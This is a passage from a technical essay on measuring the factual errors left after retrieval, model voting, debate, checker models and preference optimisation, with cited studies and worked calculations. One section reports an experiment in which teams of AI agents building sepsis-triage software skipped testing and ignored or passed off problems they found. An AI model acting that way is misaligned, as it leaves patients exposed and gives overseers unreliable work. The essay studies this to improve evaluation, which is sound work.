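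These rates count claims that fail a citation check, which are not always false. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, or if the citation gives the wrong year, even when the claim is true. The check can also miss false claims, because the judge skips claims that have no citation, and a claim that faithfully repeats a false source should pass. The questions are also hard by design, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table.

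Search leaves far fewer errors on easier material. OpenAI's charts for its GPT-5 models, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show gpt-5-thinking's rate on the FActScore biographies falling from 3.7 per cent without search to 1.0 per cent with it. *HalluHard* cites a score of 95.1 per cent for the same model with search on SimpleQA, where about 3 per cent of the answer keys are wrong. Search removes nearly all the errors when the question is about one well-documented fact, but far fewer when the answer depends on details deep inside a long document.

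*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes vendors' promises about their legal research tools. Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. In a preregistered test, one LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

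The LexisNexis promise could have been true as worded, because an answer can cite only real cases and still misstate what they decided. These tools draw on their publishers' own legal databases, so hoax web pages are unlikely to explain the errors. The products date from 2024 and have probably improved since. *HalluHard* borrowed many of its legal questions from this study, but it counts single claims, so the tools' 33 per cent is not comparable with Opus's 33.0 per cent on legal cases.

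### Pages that are relevant but insufficient

A search can return pages on the right subject that still do not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context *C* as *sufficient* for a question *Q* if and only if some *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes the text sufficient.

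The definition does not require an answer key, so a firm can apply it to live traffic. Text can also meet the definition and still be wrong. For example, a 2006 page that gives a price for Welsh prescriptions counts as sufficient for the patient in Cardiff. Checking for sufficiency can therefore distinguish a failure to retrieve the needed text from a model's failure to use it correctly, but it cannot detect a false source.

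A model can do the sorting. Given one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81 per cent for checking whether the text contained the known answer. Where an answer key exists, that check is a quick first step, but it would accept a page that mentions Paris and says nothing about Ali.

Joren and colleagues then sorted the questions in three existing test sets. One of them, Musique, has questions that require combining two to four facts. Musique supplies the passages, yet 55.4 per cent of the sampled questions came with insufficient text. A firm that tested its model on Musique without checking the passages would blame the model for many errors that the text had made hard to avoid.

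The larger models did well when the text was sufficient, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Better search alone would not have fixed those errors. When the text was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model filled the gap from memory. For example, one text listed the actresses in the film *Claudine's Return* but not the roles in an earlier television series that the question asked about. A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

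The models also declined fewer questions when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. GPT-4o went from 34 to 31 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100 to 19 per cent. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may raise a model's confidence. Some of the fall is expected, however, because documents make some unanswerable questions answerable. Gemini could also almost certainly have answered some questions without documents, so its 100 per cent probably has more to do with the prompt than with its knowledge. A cleaner measure would count abstentions only where the text is insufficient to answer the question, because a fall there means more guessing.

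### When the page contradicts the model's memory

Search can also replace a model's correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from memory, and the pages that search returns are right on 95 of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, the page corrects a wrong answer on 19 questions, contradicts a right answer on 4, and is wrong along with the model's memory on 1. A model that always follows the page therefore makes 5 errors instead of 20, but 4 of the 5 are on questions it would have answered correctly without search. A closed-book test would not show those 4 errors.

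Having the model favor its memory over the retrieved page more often would reduce errors only if it could identify which pages are unreliable. If it followed its memory in one conflict in ten, picked at random, it would on average recover 0.4 of the 4 answers where the page is wrong and lose 1.9 of the 19 where the page is right, for a total of 6.5 errors.

A tester can measure both tendencies with two sets of questions. The first set contains questions that the model answers correctly from memory, each paired with a page altered to give a wrong answer. Earlier researchers made such pages by swapping a name or by asking a model to write text supporting the wrong answer. The second set contains questions that the model gets wrong from memory, each paired with a correct page. Both scores are necessary, because a model that copies whatever it reads will get a perfect score on the second set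 and zero on the first. Kumar and Chopra's results on false "verified source" notes suggest that many models lean towards copying.

### Outdated, false and planted pages

Pages can be wrong because they are out of date, because their writers made a mistake, or because someone wants to deceive. Comparing several sources can expose honest mistakes, but it is less effective against deliberate falsehoods, because one person can publish the same falsehood on twenty sites and word it to match the queries people are likely to type.

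For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK, much like the wrong answers to the patient in Cardiff.

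Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate. Repeating them daily is more useful, because search results and policies change, and a test on one day records only that day's errors. But Full Fact could not see from outside whether a chatbot had read an old page or answered from old training text. Reading old pages calls for a search that takes account of dates, while answering from old training text calls for a system that searches more often.

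A separate analysis by Full Fact (2026), published in August, comes closer to separating the causes. The charity asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. Before publication, a chatbot that searched might have found only the false claim. Afterwards a correction was online, so a chatbot that still gave a wrong answer did not search, did not find the correction, or found it but did not use it.

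A firm can repeat this test with its own documents by planting a false page in a copy of its index, asking the questions that the page answers, then adding a correct page and asking again. Errors that disappear the second time came from a missing correction. If an error persists, the firm can check the log to see whether the correct page reached the model.

### Whether closed-book errors still matter

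Some developers object to closed-book tests and argue that only results with search on should count. They train their models to use search and offer it in their products, so an error rate measured with search off applies to a system that few customers use. The near-perfect SimpleQA scores with search support this view, at least for short questions.

The opposing view is that no system can search for every statement it makes. A model answering a question about a disease may need to search once for the latest guideline, but it will still write thirty other sentences from memory. Suppose an answer contains 40 factual statements, and searches cover 25 of them. If 2 per cent of those 25 statements and 10 per cent of the other 15 are false, the answer contains on average 0.5 false statements that were covered by searches and 1.5 that were not. Three quarters of the errors then come from statements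 written from memory, which a closed-book test measures.

A developer could run a check like *HalluHard*'s on every answer before the user sees it. Checking roughly 120 claims cost about 11 cents in search fees, plus the cost of the model that read the results. Cost is a smaller obstacle than the time the check takes, the facts that appear on no page, and the judge's own mistakes.

The disagreement depends on what share of statements in real answers rest on something the system looked up, which can be measured from logs. If the share is 95 per cent, closed-book errors are a minor matter, but if it is 60 per cent, they are probably most of what remains. A buyer should look first at the results with search on, because those describe the product. Closed-book knowledge still affects these results indirectly, since the model uses it to decide when to search, to word the query and to notice that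 a page looks wrong.

### The gold-passage test

An *oracle test* replaces one part of a system with a perfect one, to show how much error the other parts cause. For retrieval, the perfect part is a passage that a person has chosen and checked. The test goes as follows:

1. Collect the questions that the system gets wrong with search on.
2. For each one, find a passage that answers the question, and confirm that it is true, current and sufficient.
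3. Turn search off, give the model the question and the passage, and run it several times.
4. Count the questions that are still wrong.

Whatever is still wrong at the end would survive a perfect search engine. If nothing is, the developer can work on search alone.

The passage should be about as long as the pages the system normally handles, because a single sentence containing the answer can make reading too easy and distort the result. Joren and colleagues warn that even the "golden" documents in published test sets vary in how much information they give the model, so the second step includes a check that the passage is sufficient to answer the question. The tester should also supply passages for a sample of questions that the system already gets right, because some of those answers may turn wrong.

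Two earlier results already amount to tests of this kind, and they show that how many errors a perfect search would leave depends heavily on the task. In the test by Hu and colleagues, supplying the scientists' profiles removed every error in most settings. But most of the unsupported statements that Ravichander and colleagues examined in news summaries arose when the model garbled an article it already had.

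### Dividing 100 errors

Suppose a housing charity runs an assistant with search. It answers 1,000 test questions and gets 100 wrong. The staff go through the log and assign each error to the first step that failed:

- In 22 cases the system did not search.
- In 35 it searched, but the text it passed to the model was insufficient.
- In 28 the text contained the right answer, and the model gave a different one.
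- In 15 the text contained a wrong answer, and the model repeated it.

The staff don't need an answer key to identify the first two groups or run the sufficiency check, but they need one to tell the last two groups apart, because that depends on whether the page was right. They then run the gold-passage test on all 100.

| First failure in the log | Errors | Right with the correct passage | Still wrong |
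|---|---|---|---|
| Did not search | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Did not find | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| Did not read correctly | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| False source | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Perfect retrieval would cut the charity's error rate from 10 to 3 per cent. The test leaves 30 errors, and only 18 of them are among the 28 that were logged as reading failures. The model got the other 10 of those 28 right once it had one clean passage in place of five competing pages. The remaining 12 errors in the test had been logged as search or source failures, but they also involved a reading failure, which nobody could have seen until the model had the right text.

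The staff then add each correct passage to the pages that search originally returned. Of the 70 corrected answers, 61 stay right and 9 go wrong again. A better search engine that still returns several pages could therefore fix about 61 errors. Fixing the other 9 would also require removing the distracting or false pages.

Finally, they force the system to search on the 22 questions it had answered wrongly without searching. This corrects 10 of the errors, though someone who read only the log would have expected an "always search" setting to correct all 22. Of the other 12, the system finds too little text to answer 7, misreads an accurate page on 3, and repeats a false page's claim on 2.

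Based on these figures, the charity should first improve how its system finds passages, because supplying a correct passage fixes 29 errors. The order of the smaller groups is less certain because the sample has only 100 errors. The 15 errors from false sources could easily have been 9 or 23 with another set of questions.

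## Measuring what agreement among models leaves

Unlike search, asking the model again or asking other models adds no new documents, so it can correct an error only if at least one reply contains the right answer or leads to it. The system must then pick that answer without knowing which one is right. How many errors remain depends mostly on how often the models are wrong on the same questions, which their separate error rates do not measure.

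### Four procedures

| Procedure | Steps | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ask one model the same question several times with some randomness, and keep the most common answer | Slips that vary from run to run |
| Voting across models | Ask several different models, and keep the most common answer | Gaps and habits peculiar to one model |
| Debate | Let several models, or copies of one, answer; show each the others' replies and let it answer again; vote after the last round | Mistakes that a model corrects after reading a better argument |
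| Checking | Let one model answer, and ask a second to accept or reject each claim | Claims that the second model can recognise as false |

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite an early success of repeated sampling in mathematics, where it raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 points without retraining. A majority vote helps there because correct lines of reasoning end at the same number, while mistakes lead to many different ones. A missing fact tends to produce similar errors in every sample, so voting is little help. Repeated sampling can also expose semantic illusions, because the right answer turns up in some of the runs.

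A vote makes the model's most likely answer win more often, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time on 30 questions. On 10 others, it gives one particular wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise. A single run produces on average 9 errors on the first group and 7 on the second. With enough samples, the vote is right on all of the first group and wrong on all of the second. The total falls from 16 errors to 10 because voting removes 9 errors from the first group and adds 3 to the second.

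### Why voting works, and where it stalls

Suppose that each model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or all three are, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³. If *e* is 20 per cent, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. This falls to 5.8 per cent with five models, 2.0 per cent with nine and 0.4 per cent with fifteen. As long as *e* is below one half, adding enough independent models brings the error rate as close to zero as one likes, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785).

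If all fifteen models fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe the cases in between with a model from statistics called a Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each question gives model number *j* a score

*Z*ⱼ = √*r* × *U* + √(1 − *r*) × *ξ*ⱼ.

Here *U* is how easy the question is for all the models, and *ξ*ⱼ (xi) is model *j*'s own luck. Both are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two models' scores. A model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold *τ* (tau). For every model to have an error rate of *e*, *τ* must be Φ⁻¹(*e*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is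 below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For an error rate of 20 per cent, *τ* is about −0.84.

The limit for a very large group follows in three steps:

1. Fix the question, and so the value of *U*. Only luck now separates the models, so their errors are independent, and nearly the same share of a large group will be wrong every time.
2. That share is more than half when √*r* × *U* is below *τ*, because a typical model, with *ξ*ⱼ at 0, then falls below the threshold.
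3. The majority is therefore wrong whenever *U* is below *τ*/√*r*, which has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√*r*).

| Correlation *r* | Error rate of an unlimited majority when *e* is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, combining the votes of even a million models would leave more than half of the errors that one model makes. Turkmen and colleagues proved that no way of combining the votes can get below this limit. The result assumes that all models are equally accurate and equally correlated.

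The *r* in the formula is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between their marks when each answer counts as 0 or 1. With *e* at 20 per cent and *r* at 0.5, two models are both wrong on about 8.7 per cent of questions, and the correlation between their marks is about 0.29. Using 0.29 as *r* would give a limit of 6 per cent instead of 12. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) acknowledges that he made this mistake in an earlier version of his analysis.

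### How often models share a wrong answer

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

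Some of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every model in a voting group with a more accurate one may therefore lower each model's error rate but make the remaining errors harder to outvote.

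In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without search. The vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and on 43 of these at least one model had answered correctly but was outvoted. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

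Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent, and the vote beat that average by almost 10 points, which is useful to someone who does not know which model is best. But a firm with 300 marked questions can find out, and should then use the best model alone or let it vote only with others of similar strength. The vote in this study gave a model that scored 58 per cent as much weight as the best one.

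The 98.4 per cent is also about what guessing would produce. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions, so the figure does not show that the models collectively knew Colombian law. One of the five questions that every model missed was not a fair test of knowledge, because it concerned a document that the models had not received.

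### The questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured joint failure on a larger scale, with 67 models from 21 providers. Let *β* (beta) be the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. If a system can only return an answer that one of its models gave, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *β*. This limit applies to a vote and to a *router*, which chooses one model for each question. On 330 competition maths problems with free-form answers, *β* was 5.2 per cent and the best single model scored 83.6 per cent, so a vote or router could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

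Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures. Chen took 79 graduate-level science questions for which at least one model had always chosen the right option, and asked the questions again without the options. This time, there were 10 questions that every model failed. Open-ended questions are therefore better for measuring how often models fail together in ordinary use.

Testers cannot determine *β* from correlations between pairs of models, no matter how accurately they measure those correlations. Suppose two groups of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

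| Models that are wrong | Group A, questions | Group B, questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| One only | 75 (25 for each model) | 0 |
| Two only | 0 | 75 (25 for each pair) |
| All three | 25 | 0 |

In both groups, every model is wrong on 50 questions and every pair is wrong together on 25, so all the pairwise statistics are identical. Yet *β* is 25 per cent in group A and zero in group B, while voting gives 25 errors in group A and 75 in group B. A low *β* means only that at least one model usually has the right answer, so a tester must also count how often the vote chooses it.

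On the maths problems, the Gaussian model predicted that all 67 models would fail together 2.1 per cent of the time, less than half the actual rate. Chen attributes the excess to questions that every model gets wrong. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, and the estimate is based on only 17 problems. The limit formula explains why voting stops improving, but it does not forecast results for a particular group of models.

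Voting among different models can still improve accuracy when the models are about equally accurate. Across all 455 groups of three that Chen formed from 15 models, the vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. But when he matched the members for accuracy, a vote among three answers from different models beat a vote among three from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

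### Panels of model judges

Testers often use several models as judges, as FACTS Grounding does, and the judges can share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

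effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* (phi) is the average correlation between their errors, this time using the plain marks. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. However many similar judges one added, it would never be worth more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' errors are probably defensible readings. A panel checking dates against a document might therefore do better.

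All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but they were right on only 290 of those (90.9 per cent). They were also all wrong on another 22 items, where they chose different wrong labels. Disagreement would have alerted a tester to those 22, but a tester could not have used the votes to tell the 29 wrong unanimous verdicts from the 290 right ones.

### A second model as checker

For a checker, the error that matters is a false claim that both models accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between these errors, the share that both accept is

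*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and its checker accepts 5 per cent. Of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 100. If the two models' errors are independent, the checker misses 5 of those 100. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it misses about 25. A vendor that multiplied the two error rates would then predict only about a fifth of the undetected errors its customers would get.

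Taking the checker from a different developer, as is often recommended, may do little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than their family, so a firm should look first for an accurate checker. The models all judged the same fixed claims, and their errors may be more closely correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

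The study also describes a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true one. The test proves that both models accepted at least 6 per cent of the false claims. It cannot detect the other 4 cases, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. A low result therefore does not prove safety, especially for models that rarely contradict themselves.

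### More checking at the same cost

Several rounds of checking use more computation than a single answer, so a fair test compares them with a vote that uses a similar amount. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 real claims and a fixed set of passages for each. A small model had to say whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted with each other or were insufficient.

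Their checking procedure, the "Tribunal", gives the same model several roles. Two roles propose findings with quotations, and a program checks that the quotations appear in the passages. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without seeing what the proposer concluded from it. If no finding survives, the Tribunal gives no verdict. The last row of the table uses the Tribunal's verdict where there is one and the single model's verdict otherwise.

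| Procedure | Right verdicts | Errors corrected | Right verdicts lost | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 186 | | | 3,800 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 17 | 7 | 18,700 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 22 | 44 | 17,200 |
| Single model, overridden by Tribunal | 195 | 16 | 7 | 21,000 |

The vote of five, in which the model read the passages in a different order each time, did as well as the elaborate procedure, but neither came close to removing the errors. The vote left 97 of the single model's 114 wrong verdicts uncorrected and added 7 new ones. Using an auditor from another developer didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable, as between 77 and 81 per cent were right whichever models filled the roles.

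### Debate

Pavlíček and colleagues recount early work on debate among language models, in which copies of one model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. The copies gave better factual and arithmetic answers than a single call did. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds and the system then takes a majority vote. The gain over a single call could therefore come from the discussion or from the vote alone.

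In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests and compared a plain vote on the first answers with a vote after several forms of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 72.1 per cent for a single copy, 73.8 for the best form of debate and 76.9 for the plain vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. The plain vote also took less computation because it skipped the debate.

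Qwen's result depends heavily on one test. In arithmetic, the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate 76. On the other six tests, the debate averaged 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2, so the extra rounds of discussion added almost nothing.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion alone may not help. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, picks its reply at random in proportion to the weights, and then adds weight to each answer it sees from the others. If the agents start with a 60 per cent chance of being right, about 60 per cent of the replies they read are right. Some groups then drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but on average the chance stays at 60 per cent, which makes the process what mathematicians call a *martingale*.

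This model assumes that agents only count replies. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate can raise average accuracy, and some evidence shows that it sometimes does. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Teams of different models overturned 64 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 per cent for teams of identical models. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. But a vote over nine independent samples did about as well as three agents debating for three rounds, and used the same amount of compute.

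Debate did win a comparison in *MADIAVE* (2025) that allowed each method ten calls to GPT-4o. The task was to infer product attributes that a listing only implies, and debate scored 87.9 per cent, the vote 86.7 and a single answer 85.7. Pavlíček and colleagues also describe experiments in which two debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see, and must argue from quotations that software has checked. The debate gives the judge information from the text, which a vote among judges who have not seen it could not do.

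An average can also hide large changes in both directions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting overall, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes the risk that debate ends in a false consensus when agents give way to social pressure. A tester should therefore save every agent's first answer and count corrections and new errors separately. If a debate turns 12 wrong answers right and 10 right answers wrong, a rule for when to keep the first answer could help more than another round.

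### When each agent leaves the checking to others

So far, every model has had to either answer or check. Many products instead divide the work among a team of agents, and none of them may be assigned to check the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required catching at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible.

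With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and more likely to ignore the problems they found or treat them as someone else's. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the system.

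This experiment measured a choice between safety and cost, not factual errors, so the size of the gap does not apply to a team that writes reports, though the mechanism might. A firm can test this by planting 50 known falsehoods in the source notes, giving the same notes to a single agent and to a team, and counting how many of the falsehoods appear in each final report.

### What unanimity removes

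A cautious system can be set to answer only when all its models agree. This lowers the number of wrong answers, but partly because the system answers fewer questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured both effects with groups of five models drawn from a pool of 38. The table gives average results on ten benchmarks for their comparison groups.

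| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 agree | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 15% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 51.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 | 10% |
| All 5 agree | 28.2 | 1.9 | 69.9 | 6% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority removes 10.8 wrong answers and 43.4 right ones. If the system had instead kept the majority rule and skipped questions at random until it answered only 30 in 100, it would have given about 4.5 wrong answers. By this rough calculation, about 8 of the 10.8 wrong answers disappear because the system answers fewer questions, and fewer than 3 because unanimous answers are more reliable.

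Tieman and Markou used a more careful version of this comparison to test whether groups with more varied members do better. They chose the varied groups by how differently the models wrote their replies to unrelated prompts. When four of five models had to agree, the varied groups gave 5.0 wrong answers per 100 questions and the comparison groups gave 5.7, but the varied groups also answered fewer questions. By interpolating linearly between the comparison groups' results under the three rules, the researchers estimated that those groups would give 5.1 wrong answers per 100 questions at the varied groups' coverage. Almost the whole advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions.

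Under majority voting, the varied groups gave fewer wrong answers than the others at the same coverage: 14.4 versus 15.4 per 100 questions on the seven benchmarks that allowed the comparison. Varied models are less likely to form a majority around the same false answer, but most of the shared errors remained.

### Counting unanimous wrong answers

To show that agreement is enough for some class of questions, a tester has to measure how often all the models give the same wrong answer. The measurement takes five steps:

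1. Fix the models, the prompts and the voting rule.
2. Collect new questions of the kind the system will receive, and have people establish the answers from reliable sources.
3. Ask every model for a free answer, without options.
4. Group the answers by meaning, so that "1 May" and "the first of May" count as the same.
5. Count the questions on which all the models agree, and how many of those shared answers are wrong.

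The questions must be new because a team that tries many combinations of models on one set will pick a combination that happens to do well on it. The models may also have seen published questions in training, which could make them agree on right answers more often than they would in use.

Suppose five models, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, answer 1,000 new questions. They all agree on 700, and 14 of those unanimous answers are wrong. That is 1.4 per cent of all questions and 2 per cent of the unanimous answers. If the errors were independent, all five models would be wrong together about once in 100,000 questions, and even then they would not always give the same wrong answer. Practically all 14 errors therefore have causes the models share, and a sixth similar model would probably repeat most of them.

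If none of the 700 unanimous answers were wrong, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate among such answers was below about 0.4 per cent. Agreement would then be good enough for many uses, though only on the 70 per cent of questions where the models agree. For a dosage calculator, 0.4 per cent could be far too high. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 unanimous answers with no errors.

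The rate can also differ between subjects. If the 14 wrong answers all concern rules that changed last year, the models probably learned the same outdated rules, and the system should search for the current ones even when all five agree.

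## Measuring what preference optimisation leaves

Preference optimisation changes a model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the better answer, whereas voting chooses among answers that models have already written. Developers mostly use preference optimisation to make models helpful, but it can also improve accuracy if a fact-checker decides which answer is better. All the checking then happens during training, so users don't have to wait longer for their answers.

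### From sampled answers to pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, worked out a procedure that later studies have adapted. For biographies, it has five steps:

1. *Sample.* The model writes ten short biographies of the same person, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. *Split.* A second model splits each biography into single claims, as in FActScore.
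3. *Check.* A small fact-checking model scores the biography by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
4. *Pair.* Any two biographies of the same person with different scores form a pair, and the higher-scoring one is preferred. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320.
5. *Train.* The model learns from the pairs to favour the preferred answers.

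Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs neither Wikipedia nor any other reference text. They turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question 20 times and scored the claim by how often the most common answer came up. However, a claim gets the highest score even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### The loss for one pair

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one pair, the direct preference optimisation loss is

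*L* = −log *σ*( *β* log[*π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] ).

- *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training writes answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
- *β* (beta) is a positive number. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to the reference.
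- *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The preferred answer has 9 true claims out of 10, while the rejected one, which calls him a flautist, has 6. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0, *σ*(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the model is three times as likely as the reference to produce the preferred answer and a fifth as likely to produce the rejected one. With *β* at 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.1 × log 3 − 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.27, and the loss has fallen to 0.57.

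The loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. It would fall even if the preferred answer became half as likely, provided the rejected one became a thirtieth as likely. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the model writes the preferred answer more often.

The loss also treats each answer as a whole, so training on this pair favours the one false claim in the preferred biography and discourages the six true claims in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the false ones in rejected answers.

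### Scoring new answers during training

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed pairs with a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for each new answer the model writes. Training maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where the second term is a charge for moving away from the reference. The reward can come from a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic fact-checker. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum, with the reward implied by the pairs. The practical difference is that reinforcement learning keeps scoring fresh answers, so the checker must be fast and the model gets many chances to find its weaknesses.

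Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time to check one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The main part of their reward is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *F* is the number that web search supports. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, and one with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.86. Without the added 1, the first answer would score higher, at 1 against 0.9.

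### The first results

The table gives average numbers of claims per answer from the two early studies. Tian and colleagues tested on people and medical conditions that were not in the training set. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained on 500 people and tested on 183.

| Model and preferred answers | Correct before | False before | Correct after | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
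| Tian: Llama-2 7B, biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Tian: Llama-2 7B, medical questions | 11.8 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
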